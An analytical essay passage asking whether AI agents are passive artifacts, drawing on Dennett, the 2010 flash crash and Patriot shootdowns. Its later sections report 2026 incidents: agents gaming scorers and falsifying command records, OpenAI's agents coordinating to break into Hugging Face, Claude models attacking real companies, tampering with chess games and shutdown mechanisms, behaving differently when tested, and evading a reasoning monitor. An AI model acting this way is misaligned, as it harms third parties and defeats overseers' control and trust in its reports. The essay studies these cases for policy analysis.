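An objection to this comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do in *Intentional Systems* (1971). From the physical stance, one traces the electrical processes inside it. From the design stance, one follows its program and assumes that it works properly. From the intentional stance, one assumes that it has certain information and the goal of winning, and works out the most rational move. By 1971, the best chess computers were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine as a rational player.

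If attributing goals is only a strategy for making predictions, whether a thing has a goal may seem to depend on who is looking. A knife's lack of goals would then not be a fact about the knife, and couldn't justify an analogy. Dennett (1981) gives a comic example of the problem in *True Believers*. One could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put.

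Dennett replied that people are free to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. Applied to the lectern, it gives no prediction that people didn't already have. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, including the finger movements that dial the phone to order 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. The blocking test looks for this kind of pattern, in which different movements lead to the same end. A frog gets out from under the jar and a bubble doesn't, and this difference doesn't depend on how an observer describes them.

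This reply does not answer a more technical version of the objection. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) starts from the idea that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. It is right that such interpretations are easy to find. But Dennett's discussion of the thermostat suggests that some systems allow fewer of them than others. The simple mechanism in a thermostat could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it is hard to say that its state is about heat. If engineers give it eyes to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, fewer and fewer other interpretations will fit.

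Lacking goals is therefore a matter of degree, and for simple systems there may be no fact about exactly which goal they have. A forum post, *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, advises people working on AI safety to stop arguing about whether future systems will "be agents". This advice is sensible if they instead ask which obstacles a system gets around, because the saying about knives no longer holds once an artifact finds a harmful route that no person chose.

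### Does agency require consciousness?

Another objection is that only a conscious being can really have a goal or resist anything. Mukherjee and Chang accept a version of this premise, describing the agency of AI systems as functional and lacking the conscious intentionality of human agency. Similarly, some sceptics say that a thermostat behaves in some ways like an agent but isn't one. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) replies that simple systems are worth studying even if the sceptics are right.

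Reserving the word "agent" for conscious beings wouldn't affect any of the four tests, which concern what a thing does when people leave it alone, block it, forecast it or try to stop it. Dennett similarly thought people could successfully treat a chess computer as having goals without first deciding whether it was conscious. A fully paralysed patient can be awake and unable to affect anything, so consciousness isn't enough for steering towards an outcome either. Consciousness may well matter to the separate questions of whether a machine deserves blame or moral concern.

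In a 1950 passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, Rosenblueth and Wiener asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. They then asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls guided it instead of a human driver. In either case, the man has the same reason to jump behind a tree and to expect the car to come round it.

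## Were past technologies all passive?

The claim that every invention before AI was a mere tool is false if taken literally. By 1943 navies were introducing torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers, and in that year Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave a target-seeking torpedo as their example of a machine with a purpose of its own. The claim may still hold for some of the four properties, or for most artifacts.

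The table applies the four tests to seven artifacts in normal use. A passive artifact would score "yes" in every column.

| Artifact | Inert? | Goal-less? | Predictable? | Non-resistant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes: it moves only when someone swings it | Yes: if the nail bends, the hammer doesn't adjust | Yes: a carpenter can forecast each blow | Yes: it stops when the hand stops |
| Land mine | No: it can explode years after the soldier who laid it has left | Yes: it never looks for a victim | Partly: pressure sets it off, but nobody knows who will step on it | Yes: some mines punish tampering, but always in the same way |
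| Thermostat | No: it runs the heater while the household sleeps | No: it runs the heater for longer if a window is open | Yes: the setting tells the owner when it will switch | Yes: it does nothing to stop someone turning it off |
| Power reactor | No: the fuel still gives off heat after shutdown | Partly: the fuel has no goal, but automatic controls hold the output near a set level | Partly: normal running is easy to forecast, accidents much less so | Yes: the heat is hard to remove but doesn't adapt to the cooling |
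| Homing torpedo | No: it steers itself after launch | No: it turns when the ship turns | Partly: it will chase a noise, which may come from a decoy | Partly: it adjusts when a ship dodges, but not when its own crew disables it |
| Autopilot | No: it flies while the pilot's hands are elsewhere | No: it corrects for wind to hold a course | Mostly: crews sometimes mistake which mode it is in | Yes: the pilot can disconnect it |
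| Trading algorithm | No: it goes on sending orders by itself | No: it adjusts its orders to meet a target | Partly: its rule is predictable, but its effect on the market is not | Yes: its owner or the exchange can halt it |

Only the hammer is fully passive. The land mine comes close, but it stays active after soldiers leave and kills people none of them chose, which people have argued about for decades. A tripwire mine is either off or on and does not select targets, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The US military's rules on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), cover guided munitions "capable of automated target selection". They exclude mines, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The US tried to limit how long mines stay active with a policy, since changed, that required every activated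 mine to destroy itself within 30 days, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers New US Landmine Policy* (2020). The international Mine Ban Treaty has no exception for such mines, because the victim still sets off the explosion during those 30 days.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). It recovered most of the loss by the end of the day. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their findings on the crash that September, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary.

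At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm set to keep its sales at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time. This time the sale took 20 minutes.

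The rule was flawed because trading volume can rise without any new buyers. As a hypothetical example, if traders exchange 40,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm aims to sell 3,600 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 80,000, it aims to sell 7,200. Something similar happened on 6 May. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then sold them to each other. In 14 seconds, from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The price fell by 1.7% in about the same time.

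At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records that identify the account behind each trade, and found that the E-Mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, then rose 6.4% in the next 23. They concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

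The selling algorithm was not inert, since it kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., when prices were already rising fast. But the crash was mainly a failure to predict the market's behavior rather than the algorithm's. Although anyone who read the algorithm's rule could forecast how it would respond to a given volume, nobody forecast how it would interact with other firms' programs.

Nothing in the regulators' account suggests that a program tried to get round the five-second pause. The closest thing to resistance happened in the stock market. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange and so had some interest in blaming other markets, reported that certain shares kept falling after the New York Stock Exchange paused them, because orders went to other trading venues instead. One trade in the consulting firm Accenture took place at a cent a share. The orders followed existing routes, and nobody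 has suggested that a program found a new route to defeat the pause. The exchanges later cancelled the more than 20,000 trades furthest from normal prices. Regulators also closed the gap with a five-minute pause that applied to a share in all US markets at once if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that combines radar, computers and missile launchers. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped all of them. Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

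Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the Patriot missile system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little else there for Safeguard to hit, whereas the Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

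In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without the crew knowing. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second method of identification, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.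 If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile and destroyed the Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

Commanders then decided to keep launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before any shot. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. By Hawley's account, the report was false and caused by interference between radars. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher could fire as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*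 (2004) gives a different version from US Central Command, in which two batteries and a command center all mistook the plane for a missile, grew more confident because they agreed, and launched on the center's orders. The versions disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, but in both, people acted on a false report from the system.

Hawley counts the two shootdowns among 11 engagements. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, includes the F-16 incident and so counts three in 12. Those rates are high, but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down only about one flight in 20,000. Errors could make up a large share of engagements and still affect very few flights because there were so few enemy missiles. An operator could rightly trust the system about almost everything in the sky and still have good reason to doubt it when it identified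 something as a target.

Here too, the crews did not predict what the system would do, though specialists were less surprised. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and Hawley had written a paper in 1992 warning against reliance on the automatic mode. An Army technical specialist who read it after the war told him it had predicted everything that happened.

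Neither Patriot resisted being stopped. Operators could abort a missile in flight, and Hawley reports that an Army board wanted to reprimand the officer in the F/A-18 case for not doing so. After that shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, and the units launched no more missiles in the campaign. The shortage of time and the crews' training had made the systems hard to stop. Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

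No person decided to classify the Tornado as a missile. Engineers chose general criteria years earlier, and the software applied them to that plane. A defender of the passive-artifact assumption could reply that people wrote the criteria, trained the crews and switched on the automatic mode, but that doesn't show that people made every decision that mattered.

### How much of the claim survives

Nearly all the things people have made are passive. Bricks, chairs and spoons pass all four tests. The claim is much weaker for machines that control themselves, which are not new. In the 1780s James Watt fitted steam engines with a governor that let in less steam when the engine ran too fast and more when it slowed down. Such a machine is not inert once started, and it has a simple goal. Many self-controlling machines have also behaved unpredictably in conditions their designers did not expect, as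 when American warning computers falsely reported a Soviet nuclear attack in 1979.

The claim that past technologies were passive holds best for resistance to shutdown. No machine in the table acts to stop its own operator from switching it off, and the torpedo counters only the manoeuvres of the ship it is chasing. The torpedo's goal is also fixed and narrow, like the thermostat's temperature or the autopilot's course, and it has only one way to pursue that goal. People who compare AI with past machines in general therefore can't assume that those machines were inert or had no goals, but they can assume that someone set the goal and that the off switch worked.

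### Animals, mercenaries and companies

People also have long experience of things that resist control. A sheepdog chooses its own path round the flock, and a horse may refuse a fence. The Roman historian Livy wrote that the Carthaginian commander Hasdrubal gave his elephant drivers a chisel and a mallet so that they could kill an animal that panicked and turned on its own side. Training shapes working animals' behaviour without fixing it, and the animals choose how to carry out a task. If the same is true of AI, the comparison is justified, and it supports testing each system before trusting it and keeping it contained.

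The comparison with animals fails when it matters how far ahead a system can plan. A dog may dig under a fence, but it can't spend a month preparing its escape or explain its method to a thousand other dogs. Hasdrubal's elephants did not know that their drivers carried chisels to kill them if they ran out of control, whereas a system trained on human writing can describe how people would shut it down. Dogs are also about as clever as they were a century ago, so a fence that could hold them then still can, while AI systems improve from year to year.

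Harari chose hired soldiers because they can plan. He was right to call his story of Vortigern part myth. Gildas, a British monk who probably wrote in the sixth century, tells of a "proud tyrant" who invited Saxons to fight raiders from the north. In his version, the Saxons rebelled after complaining that their rations were too small. Bede, writing in 731, nearly three centuries after the supposed events, names Vortigern and adds that people in the Saxons' homeland heard that the island was fertile and its defenders weak. Harari's version is closer to Bede's. Modern historians doubt many of the details, including whether Vortigern existed as described, and archaeologists and geneticists have found evidence of a long migration that a single invitation would not explain. The story is therefore weak evidence about mercenaries. A better example is the revolt of Carthage's hired troops in 241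 BC, described by the Greek historian Polybius. The troops had quarrelled with Carthage over their pay, and Carthage took more than three years to defeat them.

The comparison with mercenaries rests on the fact that they have interests of their own, which pay only partly satisfies, and enough strength to act on them. Soldiers plainly want food, land and their lives, but someone has to prove that an AI system has comparable interests, and Harari did not. The comparison also fails in ways that make AI easier or harder to control. A king could not examine a mercenary's mind, rehearse a thousand battles with him or retrain him overnight, but developers can do something like each of these with a model. A paymaster could withhold wages and crucify the ringleaders, as Carthage did, but neither threat has an obvious counterpart for software.

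Companies are closer to machines, since people create them deliberately for a purpose, but they lack all four passive properties. A company keeps operating after its founders die, pursues profit by new routes when a law blocks the old one, and can lobby or sue a regulator that tries to stop it. The Patriot missiles did not resist correction, but *Machine Failing* argues that large defence contractors have used their ties with politicians and officials to keep a way of developing software that leaves soldiers' feedback until too late. The fact that would justify comparing AI to companies is that an organised system can pursue an outcome persistently, and adapt to its overseers, even if no individual within it wants all the results.

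But a company consists of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go to prison. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Harari said at Davos that although the law treats companies as persons, human executives and shareholders make their decisions, and that AI systems will soon be able to run a company without them. Even while people still run a company, giving its accounting to an AI agent removes the clerk who might have refused to falsify the books, though courts can still punish the directors.

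## How passive are today's AI agents?

A company that hands its accounts to an AI agent needs to know which of the four passive properties the agent has, and that varies with the model, the tools and the task. The best evidence concerns the most capable agents of 2025 and 2026. Much of it comes from tests in which developers or outside evaluators gave agents hard problems to work on alone.

### Inertness

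Model weights in storage do nothing, and a running agent stops when it finishes its task or uses up its budget, or when someone ends the run. Until then, it can take many actions that nobody decided on in advance.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how much AI agents can do, the 50% time horizon. This is the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread. METR updated the measure in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish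 tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 17.5 times since GPT-5, or slightly more than four doublings. At 3.6 months each, these would take about 15 months, which fits the dates.

The scale is uneven. Fithian recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The measure is also less informative about work that a computer can't check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

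The bigger problem with using time horizons to judge inertness is that they measure how hard a task is, and an agent might do a person's week of work in an afternoon. The length of actual runs is better evidence. In hacking exercises that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed in September 2026, single runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work with no human turns. Some OpenAI agents worked for several days in July. These agents clearly fail the test of inertness because, unlike a bullet in flight, they were still choosing what to do long after anyone had last given them an instruction.

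### Goal-lessness

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, used chess to run what amounts to a blocking test. It told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program they cannot beat. OpenAI's o3 never won by normal play, but it tampered with the game in 88% of its runs (Ward 2026, *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*). The earlier o1-preview tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs.

Like William James's frog, o3 left the direct route to reach its outcome. A person supplied the goal by telling the model to win, but the test is only whether the system steers towards an outcome, wherever the goal came from. The figures for o1-preview also show that an agent may find a way round in some runs but not others.

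In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured such differences of degree by testing how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. They tested the abilities that a task required, such as gathering information and carrying out a plan, worked out how well the model would do if it used them fully, and compared this with its actual performance. Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short, so a model that fails at a task may still have been able to do it. Prompts meant to motivate the models made only a moderate difference. The models are now more than a year old, and the method measures how fully a model pursues a given goal, not which goals it will pursue when the obvious way to achieve that goal is blocked.

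### Predictability

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

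According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An operator who forecast that GPT-6.2 Astra would not cheat would be right in about 99.2% of runs. The best single forecast for Gemini 3.8 Flash is that it will cheat, which would be wrong in more than a third of runs.

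A low cheating rate still matters if an agent does many tasks. If GPT-6.2 Astra did 100 tasks like those in the test, each with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. The operator could expect a cheat eventually but couldn't predict which task it would happen in.

The rates also depend heavily on the kind of task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of Gray Swan's best performer, attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.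 The Gray Swan and AISI results concern different versions of the model, but they suggest that a good record on office tasks is a poor guide to conduct on hacking tasks.

It is even harder to predict a model's behavior from tests if the model acts differently when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic ran into this problem when it simulated an incident in which one of its models had attacked real systems. Two newer models still took harmful actions in some runs, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't settle what they would do if the target were real. Anthropic also found that the model in the original incident was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

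### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers the period up to 13 July.

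OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent received a target program with a known flaw and instructions to use only that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data, the "flag". The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken through the specified flaw, so many agents were unintentionally given an impossible task. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against hacking switched off for the evaluation.

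OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some agents with impossible tasks noticed that they shared infrastructure with other agents, and on the evening of 8 July one of them used it to post a message asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the intended flaws. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents got the flags, so they could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the paper that describes the benchmark, and in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would check. Hundreds of agents then spent days working on ways to deceive it, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own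 tasks, because the results might help the others.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents searched for records of earlier ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scorer worked, and on 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got into the company's systems. Of the 533 agents active on the message board in that period, over 90% quickly joined the attack, and about 700 took part in total.

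Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or in records of other runs, and 21 in helping other agents. Most had several motives, and for about 60% of them the main one was understanding the scorer. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely.

The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators describe one agent that declined altogether after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. A second kept using stolen access but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, but obeyed when a fourth vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real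 person. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) may help explain why so many agents joined. Vaid ran 20,111 agents on tasks with automatic checks. When agents saw an empty record of their teammates' work, 33% cheated in the first round, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating an automatic check is much less serious than breaking into a company, so the experiments support only part of the explanation. Another part, according to an OpenAI researcher, is that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

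The inquiry had serious limits. OpenAI set its dates and could remove confidential information, though the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not query the internal model that did most of the hacking. Because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although Sol was one of the models under investigation. They found errors in its work, expect they missed others, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of motives because they come from the board's records.

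### Anthropic's own incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. In each case the model was doing a hacking exercise against a fictional target. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As in OpenAI's evaluation, the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

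The models behaved quite differently from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, apparently because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model examined the internet it had reached and wrongly concluded that it was looking at a replica, but later stopped when it realised its mistake. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository and went on to enter a security company's database. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

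In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said. Its researchers had re-run the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw, much as Kenton and colleagues proposed for the mouse and the cheese. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about harm.

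Anthropic was assessing its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents independently. Unlike in the OpenAI case, each run involved a single instance, and Anthropic found no coordination, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. But it found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

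### Non-resistance to control

In experiments by Palisade Research, some models sometimes interfered with their shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task, while others let it work.

In the July incident, agents often adapted to automatic security checks that blocked their next step. At least 96 transcripts contained commands or results that an agent had falsified, which matters because people rely on such records to find out what an agent did. The cases the investigators found were small experiments aimed at the imagined scorer. Agents rarely reasoned about how to escape human notice, and when they did the reasoning was weak, though the search may have missed subtler examples.

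The agents offered little resistance to being stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. The investigators report no attempt to prevent it. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, one considered making a new key, found that it could not, and waited. Another told the board that its key no longer worked. Several agents had already accepted experiments that were likely to end their runs, which is evidence against a strong drive to keep running.

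Stopping one set of agents did not prevent the next from doing the same thing. In June, agents had been leaving each other messages on the same infrastructure. OpenAI paused several evaluations, fixed the vulnerability that had given agents control of that system, and erased the messages on 6 July. Two days later, new agents had found ways to communicate again. No individual agent had to adapt to the countermeasure for the behaviour to return, just as no single bacterium has to adapt for a population to become resistant to an antibiotic.

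METR also keeps a catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and used deception. A catalogue of known cases doesn't measure how common such behaviour is, but it shows that an agent's report of its own work is sometimes unreliable, so an operator who relies on that report may not know when to intervene.

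### The deflationary reading

Some commentators think these incidents show much less about AI than the headlines suggest. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that OpenAI's case was more about containment than about an attacker, and that the same is true of Anthropic's. McKerchar adds in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that long-established security practice still decides the outcome. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argues that neither company's hacks would have happened without prompting.

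Much of this is right. The agents were hacking because people had given them hacking tasks, and no filter stopped them because the developers had switched the filters off. OpenAI's agents looked for other ways to score because they had been given impossible tasks. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as planned. Its finding that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use is also plausible, since few users ask an agent to attack anything.

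The language in these accounts also leads readers to imagine more than the evidence supports. OpenAI's agents wrote "OH MY GOD!" when they found the message board, and called their experiments altruistic. Models trained on human writing readily produce such phrases, so they are weak evidence of any feeling. Wijk and colleagues warn that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read, and may have made them seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. But the main facts don't depend on this language. Agents exchanged messages, divided up work, and turned to a company outside their task when they expected the direct route to a score to fail.

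Failed containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they attacked it. A passive artifact could also get through a gap in containment, but it wouldn't then look for a target. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and the agents' instructions ruled out the methods they used. The claim about prompting is incomplete in a similar way, because a prompt can be necessary for a harm that no person decided on.

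The task and the missing safeguards also don't fully explain the agents' behavior, because models behaved differently under the same conditions. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Gray Swan's agents had ordinary tasks rather than hacking exercises, and their cheating rates still ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%.

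## Which technology analogies for AI need the artifact to be passive?

An analogy between AI and an older technology fails only if it relies on a property that AI lacks. The AI agents of 2026 keep acting without instructions, steer towards outcomes and sometimes surprise the people who run them, but these traits don't make every such analogy fail.

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 comparisons for AI, including tool, animal, weapon, judge and "the new electricity". Maas describes how such comparisons affect policy at every stage, from early investment to court rulings. Calling an AI system a product, for example, suggests that product safety law will cover it, though such law may miss risks that arise during development. In copyright suits against the makers of image generators, plaintiffs called the models collage tools that store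 compressed copies of their training pictures. Others replied that a model is more like an art inspector who measures every picture.

Maas holds that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for a figure of speech, but the plaintiffs drew a legal conclusion from their analogy, and that conclusion depends on whether the models store copies.

### A procedure for checking an analogy

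The check has four steps:

1. Write the analogy as an argument, with its source, its target and the conclusion it carries over.
2. Name the licensing fact by asking why the conclusion is true of the source. This step follows Norton's theory, in which a particular fact justifies each inference.
3. Ask which of the four passive properties that fact includes. To find out, imagine the source without each property in turn and see whether the conclusion still follows.
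4. Test the target for the properties that the conclusion needs.

Some argue that governments should approve AI systems as they approve medicines, after trials, since trials show whether a medicine is safe before millions of people take it. Trials work for medicines because a drug acts in later patients much as it acted in the trial's patients. This requires the drug to be predictable but not inert, since a drug goes on working long after the patient has swallowed it. If a drug acted differently whenever it was in a trial, no trial could show that it was safe.

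Medical researchers often hide who received the real drug, because patients and doctors who know may report different results. The drug itself doesn't react to being tested, but an AI model may. Anthropic's newer models, for example, took harmful actions after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation. Trials of AI systems are still worth running, but passing one is weaker evidence than it is for a drug.

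The table applies the procedure to six technologies.

| Source | Conclusion carried over | Licensing fact | Passive properties needed | Does it hold for AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Regulate users, because the danger depends on who holds the thing | A person makes every decision on which the harm depends | All four | No, though it holds for weights that nobody runs |
| Guns | Restrict sales, because the thing makes killing easier | Harm rises when the means are easy to get | None | Yes, wherever AI makes a harm easier |
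| Cars | Make manufacturers responsible for safety | Makers control the design, and buyers can't easily judge it | None | Yes |
| Aviation | Hold new systems to existing safety standards | Companies respond to penalties | None | Yes |
| Aviation | Investigate each crash and fix its cause | A repaired fault doesn't look for another way to cause a crash | Non-resistance | Only partly |
| Medicines | Approve only after trials | The thing acts in use as it acted in the trial | Predictability | Only partly |
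| Electricity | Adoption will take decades | Organisations are slow to reorganise | None, as long as people do the reorganising | Mostly |
| Electricity | Engineers can keep it under control | Faults don't adapt to safeguards | Non-resistance | Unknown without separate proof |
| Personal computer | Nobody can build one that criminals can't use, so protect their targets | The machine doesn't know what its user is planning | Goal-lessness | Less well than for computers |

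The same technology can support both a good analogy and a bad one, so whether AI is "like a gun" has no general answer. A conclusion drawn from an analogy needs the artifact to be passive if it relies on how the artifact itself behaves when people test it, repair it or try to stop it, but not if it relies on facts about people and companies.

After investigators traced two crashes of the Comet airliner in 1954 to metal fatigue, designers could build stronger fuselages, and the metal did not adapt to the change. But when OpenAI closed the channel its agents were using to communicate, new agents found another one within two days. AI developers can still learn a great deal from accident investigation, but they can't assume that a repair will last.

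### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case for treating AI like earlier technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and they mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation.

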